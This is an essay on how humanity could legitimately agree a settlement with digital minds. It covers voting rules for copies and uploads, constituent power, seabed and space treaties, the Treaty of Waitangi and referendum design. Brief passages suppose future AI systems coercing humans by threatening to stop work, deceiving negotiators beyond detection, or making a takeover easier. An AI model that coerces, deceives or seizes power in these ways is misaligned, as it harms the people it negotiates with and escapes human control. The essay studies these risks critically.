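Goodin thought it harmless to let people vote on matters that don't affect them, because their votes would be random and cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people without a stake often vote from prejudice. Copies of a digital mind make the problem worse. If 10 billion people each voted by tossing a coin, the gap between yes and no would typically be about 100,000 votes, but if 10 billion copies reasoned in the same way and reached the same answer, the gap would be 10 billion.

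Another rule would give an original and all its copies a single vote between them. This removes the incentive to copy, and it has some support in Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related AI instances might hold certain rights collectively. But copies that had lived apart for years could disagree as much as identical twins do, and twins get a vote each. A manufacturer could also alter each copy slightly and call it a new original. A system that can split, merge and restore itself from backups might split just before a vote and merge again afterwards, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

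Fixed blocs would give each population a set share of the vote, whatever its size. If each side had half, a unanimous digital bloc would need just one human vote for a majority. Even if humans had 75%, it would need only just over a third of them. Within the digital bloc, whoever made the most copies could still outvote everyone else.

The last option is to require separate majorities, one among humans and another among digital minds. The rules can give opposite results. Suppose that all 10 billion copies vote yes and 60% of humans vote no:

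| Voting rule | Support for the settlement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 13.2 of 18 billion votes (73%) | Passes |
| One vote per original | 3.2 of 8 billion votes, plus one (40%) | Fails |
| Two blocs of equal weight | 50% from copies and 20% from humans | Passes |
| Separate majorities | 100% of copies, 40% of humans | Fails |

Giving one vote to each original digital mind protects the human majority in this example only because there is a single original. If developers made 10 billion distinct digital minds, the rule would give the same result as one vote per copy.

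Requiring separate majorities of humans and digital minds protects humans however many digital minds there are, but it brings back the structure of a treaty, in which each of two parties has a veto. One group can come close to vetoing a settlement even when overall support is broad. Arrhenius cites an estimate that 96% of Northern Ireland's Catholics backed the Good Friday Agreement but only 52% of its Protestants did. If separate majorities had been required, a swing of little more than two points among Protestants would have defeated it.

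Bostrom and Shulman argue that if someone can manufacture voters who will dependably back a chosen cause, society has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the making of such minds. Control would mean limiting copying well before any vote, and they think society would need to be able to monitor even privately owned computers. They also suggest limiting the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally. This is in tension with their principle that two minds differing only in how they came to exist have the same moral status. They answer that equal status does not always require equal treatment, but the penalty would still fall on copies that had no part in the offence.

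### The case for membership, and the case against

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base their argument for including AI systems on John Rawls's account of who counts as a full and equal member of society. Rawls required two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one to form and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI system without feelings could have both. They don't think today's systems do, and they expect future ones to acquire these capacities only if developers deliberately build them in.

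Lazar and Howells-Whitaker object to making sentience a condition of citizenship because people reasonably disagree about what it is, and because humans could not prove their own. They also point to a long history of people denying others' standing by claiming that they lacked some inner capacity. But dropping the condition also takes a side in the disagreement, because a citizen who believes that only feeling beings have anything at stake would have to obey laws passed by the votes of beings that, in that citizen's view, have no stake. Lazar himself argued in 2023 for giving up Rawls's account to avoid this result. Even now, he and Howells-Whitaker reject extending human rights unchanged to artificial persons, partly because "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are easy to count.

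*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small percentage of the population it governs, and that a state could soon be in that position if it let a company mass-produce digital minds on its territory. If there were a trillion copies, humans would be less than 1% of the world's population.

The premise is plausible, but a government can uphold digital minds' rights without giving them votes. The essay treats protection from abuse as more basic than democratic representation, which it thinks digital minds might be owed in some circumstances. Counting heads would also let a company make a legitimate government illegitimate just by running more copies, which is a reason to control copying first. The essay suggests that early policy might concentrate on preventing the creation of digital minds. It warns that trying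 to make them full participants in markets and the legal system too soon could benefit them at humans' expense and provoke a backlash.

Many opponents want to rule out membership altogether. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. They also cite the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, which opposes both granting AI systems personhood and designing them so that they deserve it. The second demand has more force, because a being that deserves rights would still deserve them if the law withheld them.

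A narrower objection to giving digital minds votes is that a company that can choose what its products want can also choose how they vote. Parents influence their children's politics too, but they cannot produce a million children or reliably control how their children vote.

Differences in power matter too. Rawls, like Hume, relied on people being roughly equal in ability, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that artificial persons might not need to cooperate with humans on fair terms. Humans would want a settlement largely because they expected to become the weaker side, but in a joint vote the stronger side could write the terms that protect humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that giving AI systems more freedom could make a takeover easier, but could also reduce their motive for one by letting them pursue their goals openly.

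These are good reasons to keep digital minds out of the human vote, but not to let humans decide for them. Digital minds would still need their own process for giving or refusing consent, and that process would be worthless if their makers had built them to say yes.

### Where uploaded humans would vote

If humans and digital minds vote separately, someone must assign each voter to one group, and uploaded humans belong to both. Bostrom and Shulman think that a person could survive as an emulation of their brain, much as someone survives a coma. If so, people should keep their vote after uploading, as they would after a coma. If people can't survive this way, an upload is a new digital mind with the memories of a dead or living person.

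Classifying uploads as either humans or digital minds causes problems. If they voted as humans, one upload could make 10 billion copies of itself and outvote all 8 billion biological humans. If they voted as digital minds, a woman who uploaded to escape a fatal illness would lose her place among humans, and mass uploading might leave a human electorate made up largely of people who couldn't afford to upload.

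One solution is to give each human ever born one vote, split equally among the biological person and any uploads. A woman with three uploads would have a quarter of a vote, as would each upload. But a thief who copied her brain scan could dilute her vote without her knowledge, and after a century apart the four might have little in common.

Uploads could also choose whether to be counted with humanity or with digital minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human might opt into a constitution made for artificial persons, and an upload whose life depended on data centres might well want to. Uploads would have to choose before anyone knew the terms of the settlement; otherwise they could join whichever side gave their votes more effect.

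## Who has the authority to sign for humanity?

Someone would have to set the deadline for uploads to choose a side, and that person would be using power over everyone before any settlement had granted it. Whoever writes a country's first constitution is in the same position. Both would be exercising constituent power, as opposed to the powers people hold under a constitution. Macía Briedis writes in *Towards an Institutionalist Vision of Constituent Power?* that the democratic form of this power usually means the people's authority to set up a new order without obeying the legal rules of the old one.

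The Abbé Sieyès wrote the classic statement of the idea in France in 1789. Louis XVI had summoned the Estates-General, where the clergy, the nobility and the commoners (the Third Estate) traditionally voted as three blocs, so the first two could outvote the third. Sieyès put the privileged orders at about 200,000 people in a country of some 25 million. He argued that every rule of government gets its force from the nation, which exists before any constitution. Loughlin explains in *The Concept of Constituent Power* that this makes government a delegated power, and those who hold it cannot change the terms of the delegation. That June the deputies of the Third Estate declared themselves the National Assembly and went on to write a constitution.

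Americans had recently done something similar. Their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen states to agree to any change, but the men who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a replacement that took effect once nine had ratified it. The new constitution bound only the states that ratified it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, and ratified soon after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

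The sponsors of a settlement could argue, as Sieyès did for the nation, that humanity comes before every constitution and treaty, so none of them can stop it from agreeing to new terms. But Sieyès accepted that a nation acts only through representatives, and his conservative critic Joseph de Maistre concluded that the people are a sovereign who cannot exercise their own sovereignty. In practice, some group always announces what the people have decided.

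### How a people founds itself

The theory also needs a people to exist before any constitution defines it. Loughlin credits Rousseau with noticing the problem. Strangers could agree on rules for their common good only if they already thought of themselves as a community, but the agreement is supposed to create the community, so, as Rousseau put it, "the effect would have to become the cause".

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought a people could exist without any legal organisation. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928) he described a constitution as a people's decision about the form of its political life, and thought their will gave it force, not any higher principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that, in his view, a people exists when its members distinguish friends from enemies and would fight and die for the group.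 The article objects that drawing this line creates the people and settles who belongs to it, rather than protecting a people who already existed.

Schmitt wrote that humanity as a whole has no enemy, at least on this planet, so on his account it is not a political community. Humanity might become one by treating digital minds as its enemy, but it would then be badly placed to make a lasting peace with them. Schmitt also expected a dictator to suppress anyone in the group who rejected the division between friend and enemy, which in this case would mean humans who sympathised with digital minds.

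Hans Lindahl, whose work Loughlin builds on, thinks founders exercise a people's power and bring that people into being at the same time. Someone has to seize the initiative and say who belongs and what they have in common. Whether the founders spoke for a people then depends largely on whether the others come to accept that claim, as most Americans came to accept the one made in Philadelphia. If Lindahl is right, no signature on a settlement could count as humanity's until people had come to accept it, and their acceptance would mean little if they had no way to withhold it.

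Dictators have used the theory too. Verdugo's examples in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?* (2023) include the making of Pinochet's constitution in Chile and Hugo Chávez's political project in Venezuela. Some defenders respond by recognising only founding acts that meet democratic standards. Verdugo objects that countries tend to replace their constitutions in a crisis, when good democratic conditions are unlikely, and that a country with good conditions doesn't need such a drastic power. A settlement with digital minds would probably also be made in a crisis, since humans would be keenest to negotiate when digital minds were about to overtake them. That would be a bad time to organise a careful worldwide decision.

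### Governments, world citizens or both

On one view, governments should make a settlement the way they already create international institutions, by treaty, acting as agents of their peoples. Each would negotiate, sign and ratify it through its own procedures. Patberg, in *Constituent Power and the Democratic Legitimacy of Institution Building*, associates this view with Philip Pettit and Thomas Christiano, and rejects it. The view treats the founding documents of international bodies as contracts between governments. Patberg argues that these documents now function as constitutions, because they create bodies that exercise public authority, and that founding such bodies should therefore be under democratic control. By that standard, parliamentary approval of a finished settlement would not be enough. Citizens would also need a say in who negotiated it and which issues were negotiated.

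Many scholars are less worried because they think national democracies and international bodies can divide the work. Corradetti and Sartor (2016) introduce papers by others who disagree and hold that international law loses constitutional legitimacy when lawmakers cut it off from democratic control.

Locke had a narrower reason to doubt that governments could sign every kind of settlement. He argued that a legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated that power to it. *Konstituierende Autorität* (Niesen, Ahlhaus and Patberg 2015) also draws on Locke to argue that whenever a people founds a state, it lays the basis for legal relations with other states. Together, these points suggest that a government could agree with digital minds on how to divide resources, but would have to go back to its people before letting digital minds make their laws.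 The paper also distinguishes legitimate founding from successful usurpation, which matters because a settlement signed without authority might still work well.

Counting governments equally gives people very unequal weight. The less populous half of the United Nations' 193 members contains well under a tenth of the world's population. If every person had an equal vote instead, people in India and China would have more than a third of the votes. A settlement would then need the approval of individuals everywhere, and someone would still have to write the question they answered.

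Jürgen Habermas proposed that each person take part in founding the European Union twice, once as a citizen of the union and once as a member of a national people. He has also imagined a world assembly that represents both states and citizens. *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law still have a chance* (Habermas, 2006) traces this line of thought to Kant, who looked beyond a law made only for states to a "cosmopolitan condition". A settlement founded this way would need support from both the world's people and its countries. A Bolivian might vote yes as a human being, because the terms would make everyone richer, but no as a Bolivian, because they would give digital minds the salt flats that hold the country's lithium.

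Niesen, in *International Constituent Power*, allows that states, citizens or both may be the founders, depending on the kind of organisation. But Niesen notes that even in Europe theorists dispute whether there is a second group of founders besides the national peoples, and finds it far from clear that a model with both states and citizens as founders could work for a body like the United Nations.

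Mattias Kumm and Neil Walker disagreed in 2016 over how much a founding depends on anyone's will. Kumm (2009), in *The Cosmopolitan Turn in Constitutionalism*, had already described a modest use of constitutional language for international law, without claiming ultimate authority or a self-governing people behind it. Kumm also holds the more ambitious view that founders never had unlimited power, even at home. Kumm, Lang, Tully and Wiener (2014), in *How large is the world of global constitutionalism*, argue that certain basic norms make authority legitimate, and that law made by a founding people gets its validity from those norms. Kumm (2022) lists human rights, democracy and the rule of law as commitments that constrain both national constitutions and international law. A people's founding choices can also wrong outsiders, so they are not only that people's business.

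Kumm's approach would require a settlement to have acceptable terms as well as enough signatures, and no majority could sign away a minority's basic rights. Walker's reply gave more weight to the choices of actual political communities. Walker's emphasis seems right for a settlement, because general principles leave much open. Respect for human rights is compatible with humans keeping the whole galaxy, only the Earth, or 0.01% of everything. Someone has to choose among these, and the principles don't determine who.

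Others think the global order has no founder. Krisch (2016), in *Pouvoir constituant and pouvoir irritant*, calls the present order "post-constituent", meaning that tracing it to a founding power would stretch that concept too far. Thornhill (2014), in *Rights and constituent power in the global constitution*, argues that rights now bring people into a legal and political order, as founding by the people once did. A settlement might then be legitimate if it protected everyone's rights, whoever wrote it. That would reassure people who mainly want protection, but guaranteeing each person's rights does not authorise anyone to give away what people hold in common.

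### What states already do in humanity's name

Lawyers sometimes treat humanity as an owner, as in the phrase "the common heritage of humankind". Wiener and Oeter (2016), in *Who recognizes the emperor's clothes anymore?*, observe that nobody objects to this language, but that there is a dispute over who may speak for humanity. Governments claim the role for themselves, while civil society groups say governments are not representative enough.

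The deep seabed is the best-developed example. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) applies to the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, which is about half of the world's seabed. Under Article 137, all rights in the mineral resources there belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. No state or company may claim any part of the area. Companies can sell minerals mined under the Authority's rules, but nobody can sell the resources still in the ground.

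The law can recognise humanity as an owner without a world state or a world vote, but that doesn't mean humanity agreed to the arrangement or controls the International Seabed Authority, which acts as its agent. The Authority's members are about 170 governments and the European Union, and only they can instruct or replace it. After industrialised countries objected to the original terms, governments changed them in 1994, dropping a duty on mining companies to share their technology. The United States still did not join, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine the international seabed under a 1980 US law.

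The International Seabed Authority can license mining, but it cannot give the seabed away. Members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have also promised not to join any agreement that departs from the common-heritage principle. A settlement that granted seabed minerals to digital minds would break this promise unless the members released one another from it. The convention does not require them to ask the rest of humanity first.

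Governments had tried the same approach for space in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which makes the Moon, the other planets and bodies of the solar system, and their natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Fewer than twenty states have ever joined, and the United States, Russia and China never have. Saudi Arabia left in 2024. The parties were supposed to set up a regime to govern mining once it was about to become feasible, but they have not done so. A state has no obligations under a treaty it has not accepted, so a treaty made in humanity's name may bind very few states.

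Most spacefaring states belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids any state to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as its territory. If a settlement gave digital minds everything beyond Earth, the governments signing it would be handing over something they have agreed none of them owns. They could make the smaller promise not to interfere with the digital minds. It is much less clear whether they could also give up the claims of all future humans.

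### Grounds for cancelling a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may cancel its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state deceived it or bribed its representative, but it loses this right if it learns the facts and accepts the treaty anyway. Coercion is more serious, since consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the representative personally, and a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to have Prague bombed unless the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, who was ill, signed a document putting the Czech people under German protection. Hácha signed it before dawn.

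A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The International Law Commission's examples include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture and the right of peoples to self-determination. A new norm of this kind ends existing treaties that conflict with it.

The convention covers only written agreements between states. Agreements with other parties may still bind under other rules of international law, but their legal basis is weaker. In 1999 the government of Sierra Leone signed a peace accord with a rebel army and promised its members an amnesty. Five years later, judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the accord was not a treaty and that the amnesty did not stop the court from trying people for international crimes. The ruling was defensible, but it might lead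 digital minds to seek recognition as a state before signing any agreement.

If courts applied the same grounds by analogy, bribery would be fairly easy to define. If a digital mind privately offered a negotiator a cure for her dying son, that would be corruption, whereas a promise to cure everyone's children would be one of the settlement's terms. Fraud would be harder to deal with, because the victims have to discover it, and they might never do so if the other side were far better at hiding it than they were at detecting it.

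When states drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, some developing countries wanted its rule on coercion to cover economic pressure. Others refused, and the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. Digital minds that ran most of the economy might get their way just by threatening to stop work. Human workers can threaten to strike too, but few strikes could cause famine across a continent. Under the existing rule, a settlement that people accepted to avoid famine might well be valid.

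The same rule could help digital minds. A negotiator is under personal threat if the other side can delete or rewrite her, even if no one mentions it. If humans kept that power over a digital mind while it negotiated, its consent might have no effect, and the settlement could fail even if every human had freely agreed to it.

The most likely legal challenge to a settlement that permanently handed over powers of government would rest on self-determination, the right of a people to choose its political status freely. Handing over power does not automatically violate this right, since a people can use it to join another state. Challengers would argue that one generation had used up the right for all later ones. But states decide which norms are peremptory, meaning that no treaty can override them. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so a settlement that abolished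 states would leave no one able to sue there.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

Wiener and Oeter point out that the builders of modern states often pushed aside other peoples' existing political orders, and give the Māori of New Zealand as one example. In 1840 New Zealand had perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans. Māori had no central government and belonged to many kin groups, each with its own chiefs. Britain sent a naval officer, William Hobson, with instructions to seek the "free and intelligent consent of the Natives" before taking sovereignty.

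Hobson and his staff drafted a treaty in English, and the missionary Henry Williams translated it into Māori overnight with his son Edward. Chiefs debated it at Waitangi on 5 February, and more than forty signed the next day. Over the following months, officials and missionaries carried copies around the country. More than 500 chiefs signed, including at least thirteen women. Only 39 of the chiefs signed a copy in English.

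Several of the most powerful chiefs refused to sign, including Te Wherowhero of Waikato. Iwikau Te Heuheu of Ngāti Tūwharetoa signed at Waitangi, but his elder brother Mananui, the paramount chief, rejected the treaty and had the gift of blankets sent back. The Tūhoe people never signed. On 21 May, before the last copies had returned, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country, claiming the North Island by the treaty and the South Island by right of discovery.

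The two texts differ most on what the chiefs gave up:

| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave the Crown | "All the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | *Kāwanatanga*, or government |
| What the Crown guaranteed to Māori | Undisturbed possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *Tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures |

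Missionaries had formed the word *kāwanatanga* from "governor". Chiefs knew of governors from the Bible, which describes Pontius Pilate as one, and from the British colony in New South Wales. In 1835 a group of northern chiefs had declared their independence in a document that Williams also translated. It used stronger words for sovereign power, including *mana*. A chief reading the Māori treaty could reasonably conclude that the governor would control the settlers while chiefs continued to rule their own people. Nōpera Panakareao, a chief in the far north, said that the shadow of the land would go to the Queen and its substance would stay with Māori. He is said to have reversed the remark about a year later.

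Hōne Heke, the first chief to sign the treaty at Waitangi, had the British flagstaff at Kororāreka cut down repeatedly in 1844 and 1845, and war followed. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. That year several tribes made Te Wherowhero the first Māori king, and in 1863 British troops invaded Waikato. The government then confiscated more than a million acres there. Te Wherowhero had refused to sign the treaty, but his refusal did not leave his people as free as before, contrary to Locke's view of those who decline to join a political society.

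The legal standing of the Treaty of Waitangi has changed several times. In 1877, in a case where Māori relied on the treaty, Chief Justice James Prendergast called it a "simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, because he thought Māori had no political body capable of ceding it. Yet Britain had relied on the chiefs' capacity to consent when it wanted the country. After long Māori campaigning, Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear claims that the Crown had breached the treaty, and in 1985 it allowed claims dating back to 1840. In 1995 the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes and agreed to a settlement worth NZ$170 million.

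In 2014 New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal found that the chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty, but had agreed to share authority with a governor. The government answered that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question. Ten years later, a minister introduced a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, and tens of thousands of people marched to Parliament in protest. Parliament voted the bill down 112 to 11 in April 2025.

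Humans negotiating with digital minds would be somewhat like Māori in 1840, established inhabitants facing newcomers who were still few but would soon be far more numerous. The comparison is weaker on language, because a digital mind could write fluent Māori and English and might know exactly how each reader would understand a clause. If humans misunderstood what they were signing, it would more likely be because only the other side could foresee the consequences than because the translation was hurried.

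The British also had not created Māori, whereas humans would have created digital minds. Māori could keep contesting the treaty because the British were no cleverer than they were and had courts and a parliament that Māori learned to use. Humans might find it harder to use institutions that digital minds had designed.

The chiefs also had an authority that nobody has for humanity. When a chief signed or refused, a community recognised him or her as its leader, even if members disagreed about the decision. A worldwide vote is the obvious way to try to confer that authority.

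## What would a referendum prove?

If every adult voted on a settlement, no chief would need authority to sign for the rest. A herder in Niger would have as much say as the head of an AI company. Marking a ballot is also plainly an act, unlike travelling on a road or failing to emigrate, and it refers to a particular text on a particular day. Voters are harder to corrupt than negotiators, since nobody can secretly bribe five billion people. Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, trace a related argument to the British jurist A. V. Dicey, who in 1890 wanted referendums to stop governments from changing the constitution to suit themselves.

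But a ballot usually offers only two answers. Someone who liked a settlement's terms on land but hated its terms on government would have to accept both or reject both, and a mild preference would count as much as a strong one. The vote also takes place after the bargaining is over. *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) points out that voters confirm or veto what other people have written.

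Voters can reopen the bargaining by rejecting a proposal. In May 1946 French voters rejected a constitution with a single-chamber parliament, and in October they accepted one with two chambers. If the settlement was irreversible, though, sponsors could abuse repeated votes, because they would need to win only once. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of passing, ten votes would give the sponsors an 89% chance of winning at least once.

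Whoever words a referendum question can influence the answer. When Britain was preparing to vote on leaving the European Union, its Electoral Commission objected to a draft that asked whether the country "should be" a member, partly because it didn't make clear that Britain already was one. Wording could have even more influence in a vote on a settlement. If total wealth grew ten-millionfold, the 99.99% bargain could be put to voters as "Should every human become a thousand times richer?" or as "Should humanity give up 99.99% of all resources for ever?"

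### Why new constitutions almost always pass

Elkins and Hudson counted 179 new constitutions that governments put to a yes-or-no referendum between 1793 and 2016. Voters defeated only eleven, and the average yes vote was 84%. Voters approved a smaller share of amendments, passing 61% of 451 proposals.

Some drafts probably passed because people liked them, and drafters who expect a vote have a reason to write something popular. But governments can often choose whether to hold a referendum. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced ones requiring a referendum for amendments, and exactly half of the replacements were not put to a referendum. New constitutions also come more often from undemocratic states, where the official count may be false. Even in a fair vote, few people will read a text of 10,000 to 20,000 words, and Elkins and Hudson suspect that people without a real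 opinion tend to say yes. They do not measure how much each explanation contributes.

The defeats partly support the idea that governments avoid votes they might lose. In five of the eleven, a law, a court or an earlier commitment had required the government to hold the vote. In four others, ambitious or autocratic rulers misjudged the public. Uruguay's military regime lost its referendum in 1980 and introduced some of the rejected changes anyway.

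Unless people would probably have rejected terms they found unacceptable, their yes vote is not good evidence that they accept the terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of draft constitutions are ones most people would accept after careful study, and that voters approve 97% of these and 82% of the rest. Then 94% would pass, as in the historical record. A yes vote would raise the chance that a draft was acceptable only from 80% to 83%, while a no vote would lower it to 40%. If voters behaved like this, we would learn much more about public opinion from a rejected settlement than from an approved one.

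However, people do not always say yes. Kildea (2025) reports that Australians have approved 8 of 45 constitutional proposals from their federal governments, but 9 of 12 from state governments. Largely the same population voted on both, so the approval rate must depend on what governments ask and the rules for passing a proposal, as well as on how ready voters generally are to agree.

### Counting the people who stayed at home

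Suppose 60% of eligible voters vote on a settlement, and 55% of those who vote say yes. Then 33% of the electorate has agreed, 27% has refused and 40% has not voted. If the electorate was every adult on Earth, those who agreed would be about 23% of humanity, because three in ten humans are children.

Some of the silent 40% might be content with either result. Others might be ill, frightened or boycotting the vote, so silence alone would not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. Compulsory voting would leave fewer people silent, but a person who votes to avoid a fine may still have no opinion.

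The same ballots can pass or fail under different rules:

| Rule | Result with 55% yes on 60% turnout |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Fails |
| Simple majority, with at least half the electorate voting | Passes |
| Simple majority, with at least 40% of the electorate saying yes | Fails |
| Majority in every region | Fails if any region votes no |

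A simple majority gives yes and no votes equal weight, while a two-thirds rule makes each no vote cancel two yes votes. That is reasonable when people could reconsider a refusal later but could never withdraw an acceptance. It is harder to defend if refusing would be just as dangerous and irreversible. A high threshold also gives drafters a reason to bargain with minorities before the vote. Even so, if turnout were 60%, a two-thirds majority would represent only 40% of the electorate. At that turnout, 83% of voters would have to say yes for half the electorate to have agreed.

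Turnout floors can reward opponents for not voting. In the example, the opponents could defeat the settlement by staying home, since turnout would drop to 33%. In Colombia in 2003, voters mostly said yes to fifteen constitutional questions, but opponents had encouraged abstention and only one proposal got enough valid votes to pass. A worldwide floor would also give the governments of large countries a veto. If India and China, with more than a third of the world's people, kept their citizens from voting, turnout could reach half only if over three-quarters of everyone else voted.

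Requiring separate regional majorities protects regions that disagree with the overall majority. If four regions of equal size voted 60% yes and a fifth voted 35% yes, the total would be 55% yes, even though the fifth region had clearly refused. Australian referendums require a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. In 1977 a proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament together won 62% of the national vote but failed because only three states approved it. If every country had to approve a settlement, a few thousand voters in Tuvalu could block it. Larger regions would avoid this, but whoever drew their borders could decide which minorities had a veto.

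### West Papua, Quebec and Chile

In 1962 the Netherlands agreed to hand over western New Guinea, and Indonesia took control the following year. The two countries' agreement promised that all adults could take part in a later act of self-determination. Indonesia instead selected just over a thousand representatives for a population of about 800,000. They met in eight assemblies in July and August 1969, under heavy pressure from the authorities, and unanimously chose to remain with Indonesia. The UN's representative reported that the government had kept tight political control over the population. The General Assembly still took note of the result, by 84 votes to none with 30 abstentions.

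The unanimous result of Indonesia's Act of Free Choice counts against the vote. If each representative had independently had just a 1% chance of disagreeing, the chance of unanimity would have been about one in 29,000. Stacey argues in *The Tenuous Connection between Popular Sovereignty and National Referendums* that a constitution gets its claim to popular authority from guarantees of equality and free political judgment, and that a referendum can't supply these if they are missing. On this view, Indonesia could not have repaired the Act of Free Choice just by letting all 800,000 people vote under the same pressure.

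Quebec's referendum in October 1995 was free and had a turnout of 94%. Voters were asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new economic and political partnership, and the question referred them to a bill and an agreement between party leaders. The no side won by 50.6% to 49.4%, a margin of about 54,000 votes, and officials rejected about 86,000 ballots as invalid.

In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could not secede on its own authority. A referendum would have "no legal effect on its own", however large the majority. But a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate, and the negotiators would have to consider everyone's rights, including those of minorities within Quebec. The Court left politicians to decide what counted as clear. Parliament later gave that decision to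 the House of Commons, and Quebec's legislature responded with a law declaring 50% plus one vote sufficient. Unless the two sides agree on a threshold beforehand, the losers can say that the majority was not clear enough.

In October 2026, Albertans voted on even less than a mandate to negotiate separation. The vote was non-binding, and the alternative to staying in Canada was to begin the legal process for a binding referendum (Cournoyer, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, 2026), so a win for that option would only have committed Albertans to another vote. About three-quarters chose to stay in the preliminary count (BNN Bloomberg, *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation*, 2026). Turnout was 70.4% (Elections Alberta, *Referendum Official Results*, 2026), so under 18% of the electorate chose the alternative.

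Chile shows that voters can agree to a process and then reject what it produces. In October 2020, 78% of voters chose to replace the constitution that General Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980. They elected a convention of 155 members, with 17 seats for Indigenous peoples, which wrote a draft of 388 articles. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected it. Turnout rose from 51% in 2020 to 86% in 2022, when voting was compulsory. The share of the electorate voting in favour fell only from 40% to 32%, while 52% voted against the draft. Many of those opponents must have been people who did not vote in 2020.

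A second elected body, with a right-wing majority, wrote another draft with help from experts appointed by Congress. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected that one too. Chile kept its heavily amended 1980 constitution, although voters had asked to replace it. Each result was clear, but together they did not identify a constitution that most Chileans wanted. People might likewise want some settlement with digital minds but reject every draft, and if digital minds were growing stronger, each rejection would leave humans in a weaker position for the next negotiation.

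### The Venice Commission's standards

The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European governments, sets out standards for referendums in the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). The code calls for a clear question that does not mislead or suggest an answer, checked by an impartial body. Voters should receive the text and a balanced explanation at least two weeks before the vote, in minority languages as well as official ones. Both sides should get equal access to public broadcasters, and campaigns should disclose their funding. An independent body must be able to annul the result if irregularities may have changed it.

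The code advises against minimum turnout requirements, which in its example let opponents who make up 5% of the electorate defeat a proposal that 48% support. It also generally advises against requiring yes votes from a minimum share of the electorate, but accepts such a rule or a supermajority for fundamental constitutional matters. In federal and regional states, it accepts requiring separate regional majorities.

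A referendum question should not combine unrelated proposals, because a voter may want one and not another. The code exempts a complete new constitution from this rule, since its parts can't all be closely connected. The sponsors of a settlement would probably claim the same exemption. Voters would then have to accept or refuse the whole settlement, although this is the matter on which separate answers would be most useful.

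A permanent settlement would break another of the code's rules, even if the sponsors followed all the others. When an authority other than parliament calls a referendum, the result must not freeze the law indefinitely, and it should be possible to revise the text after a reasonable time. The code's standards are for votes within states, but the reason for this rule seems stronger for a vote that covers everyone.

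### Can a majority give away basic rights?

A woman may take a vow of silence for herself, but 55% of voters can't take one for the other 45%. The difference between giving up your own rights and giving up other people's can be easy to miss in a referendum, because a yes vote does both. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which protected schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote".

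Constitutions differ on whether a referendum can remove rights. Nugraha (2022), in *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Referendum*, finds that only a few expressly forbid it. Those of Peru, Ecuador and Azerbaijan do, though Azerbaijan is still not a free country. In Ireland, by contrast, the people's approval is final. Irish voters ended the constitutional ban on divorce in 1995 with 50.28% of the vote, and the Supreme Court held that an amendment properly put to the people and approved by them could not be unconstitutional.

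Switzerland checks popular initiatives before the vote, but only against rules of international law that allow no exceptions. Parliament has used this power just twice. In 1996 it stopped an initiative that would have deported some asylum seekers immediately and without appeal. The check did not stop a ban on new minarets, which voters approved in 2009 and which is still in the constitution. After voters approved the automatic deportation of foreigners convicted of certain crimes, the Federal Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to a young Macedonian who had long lived in Switzerland. Nugraha warns against reading too much into the case, because parliament could still override the court by passing a law.

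Nugraha concludes that limits are compatible with popular sovereignty only if they apply before a vote. Voters always choose from proposals that others put to them, so removing one beforehand does not overrule them, whereas a judge who strikes down the result takes the final decision from them. This explains why voters might resent a late ruling, but the court's waiting does not help someone who has lost a right. For a settlement, early review is more useful for a practical reason, since human courts might be unable to enforce a ruling after the vote.

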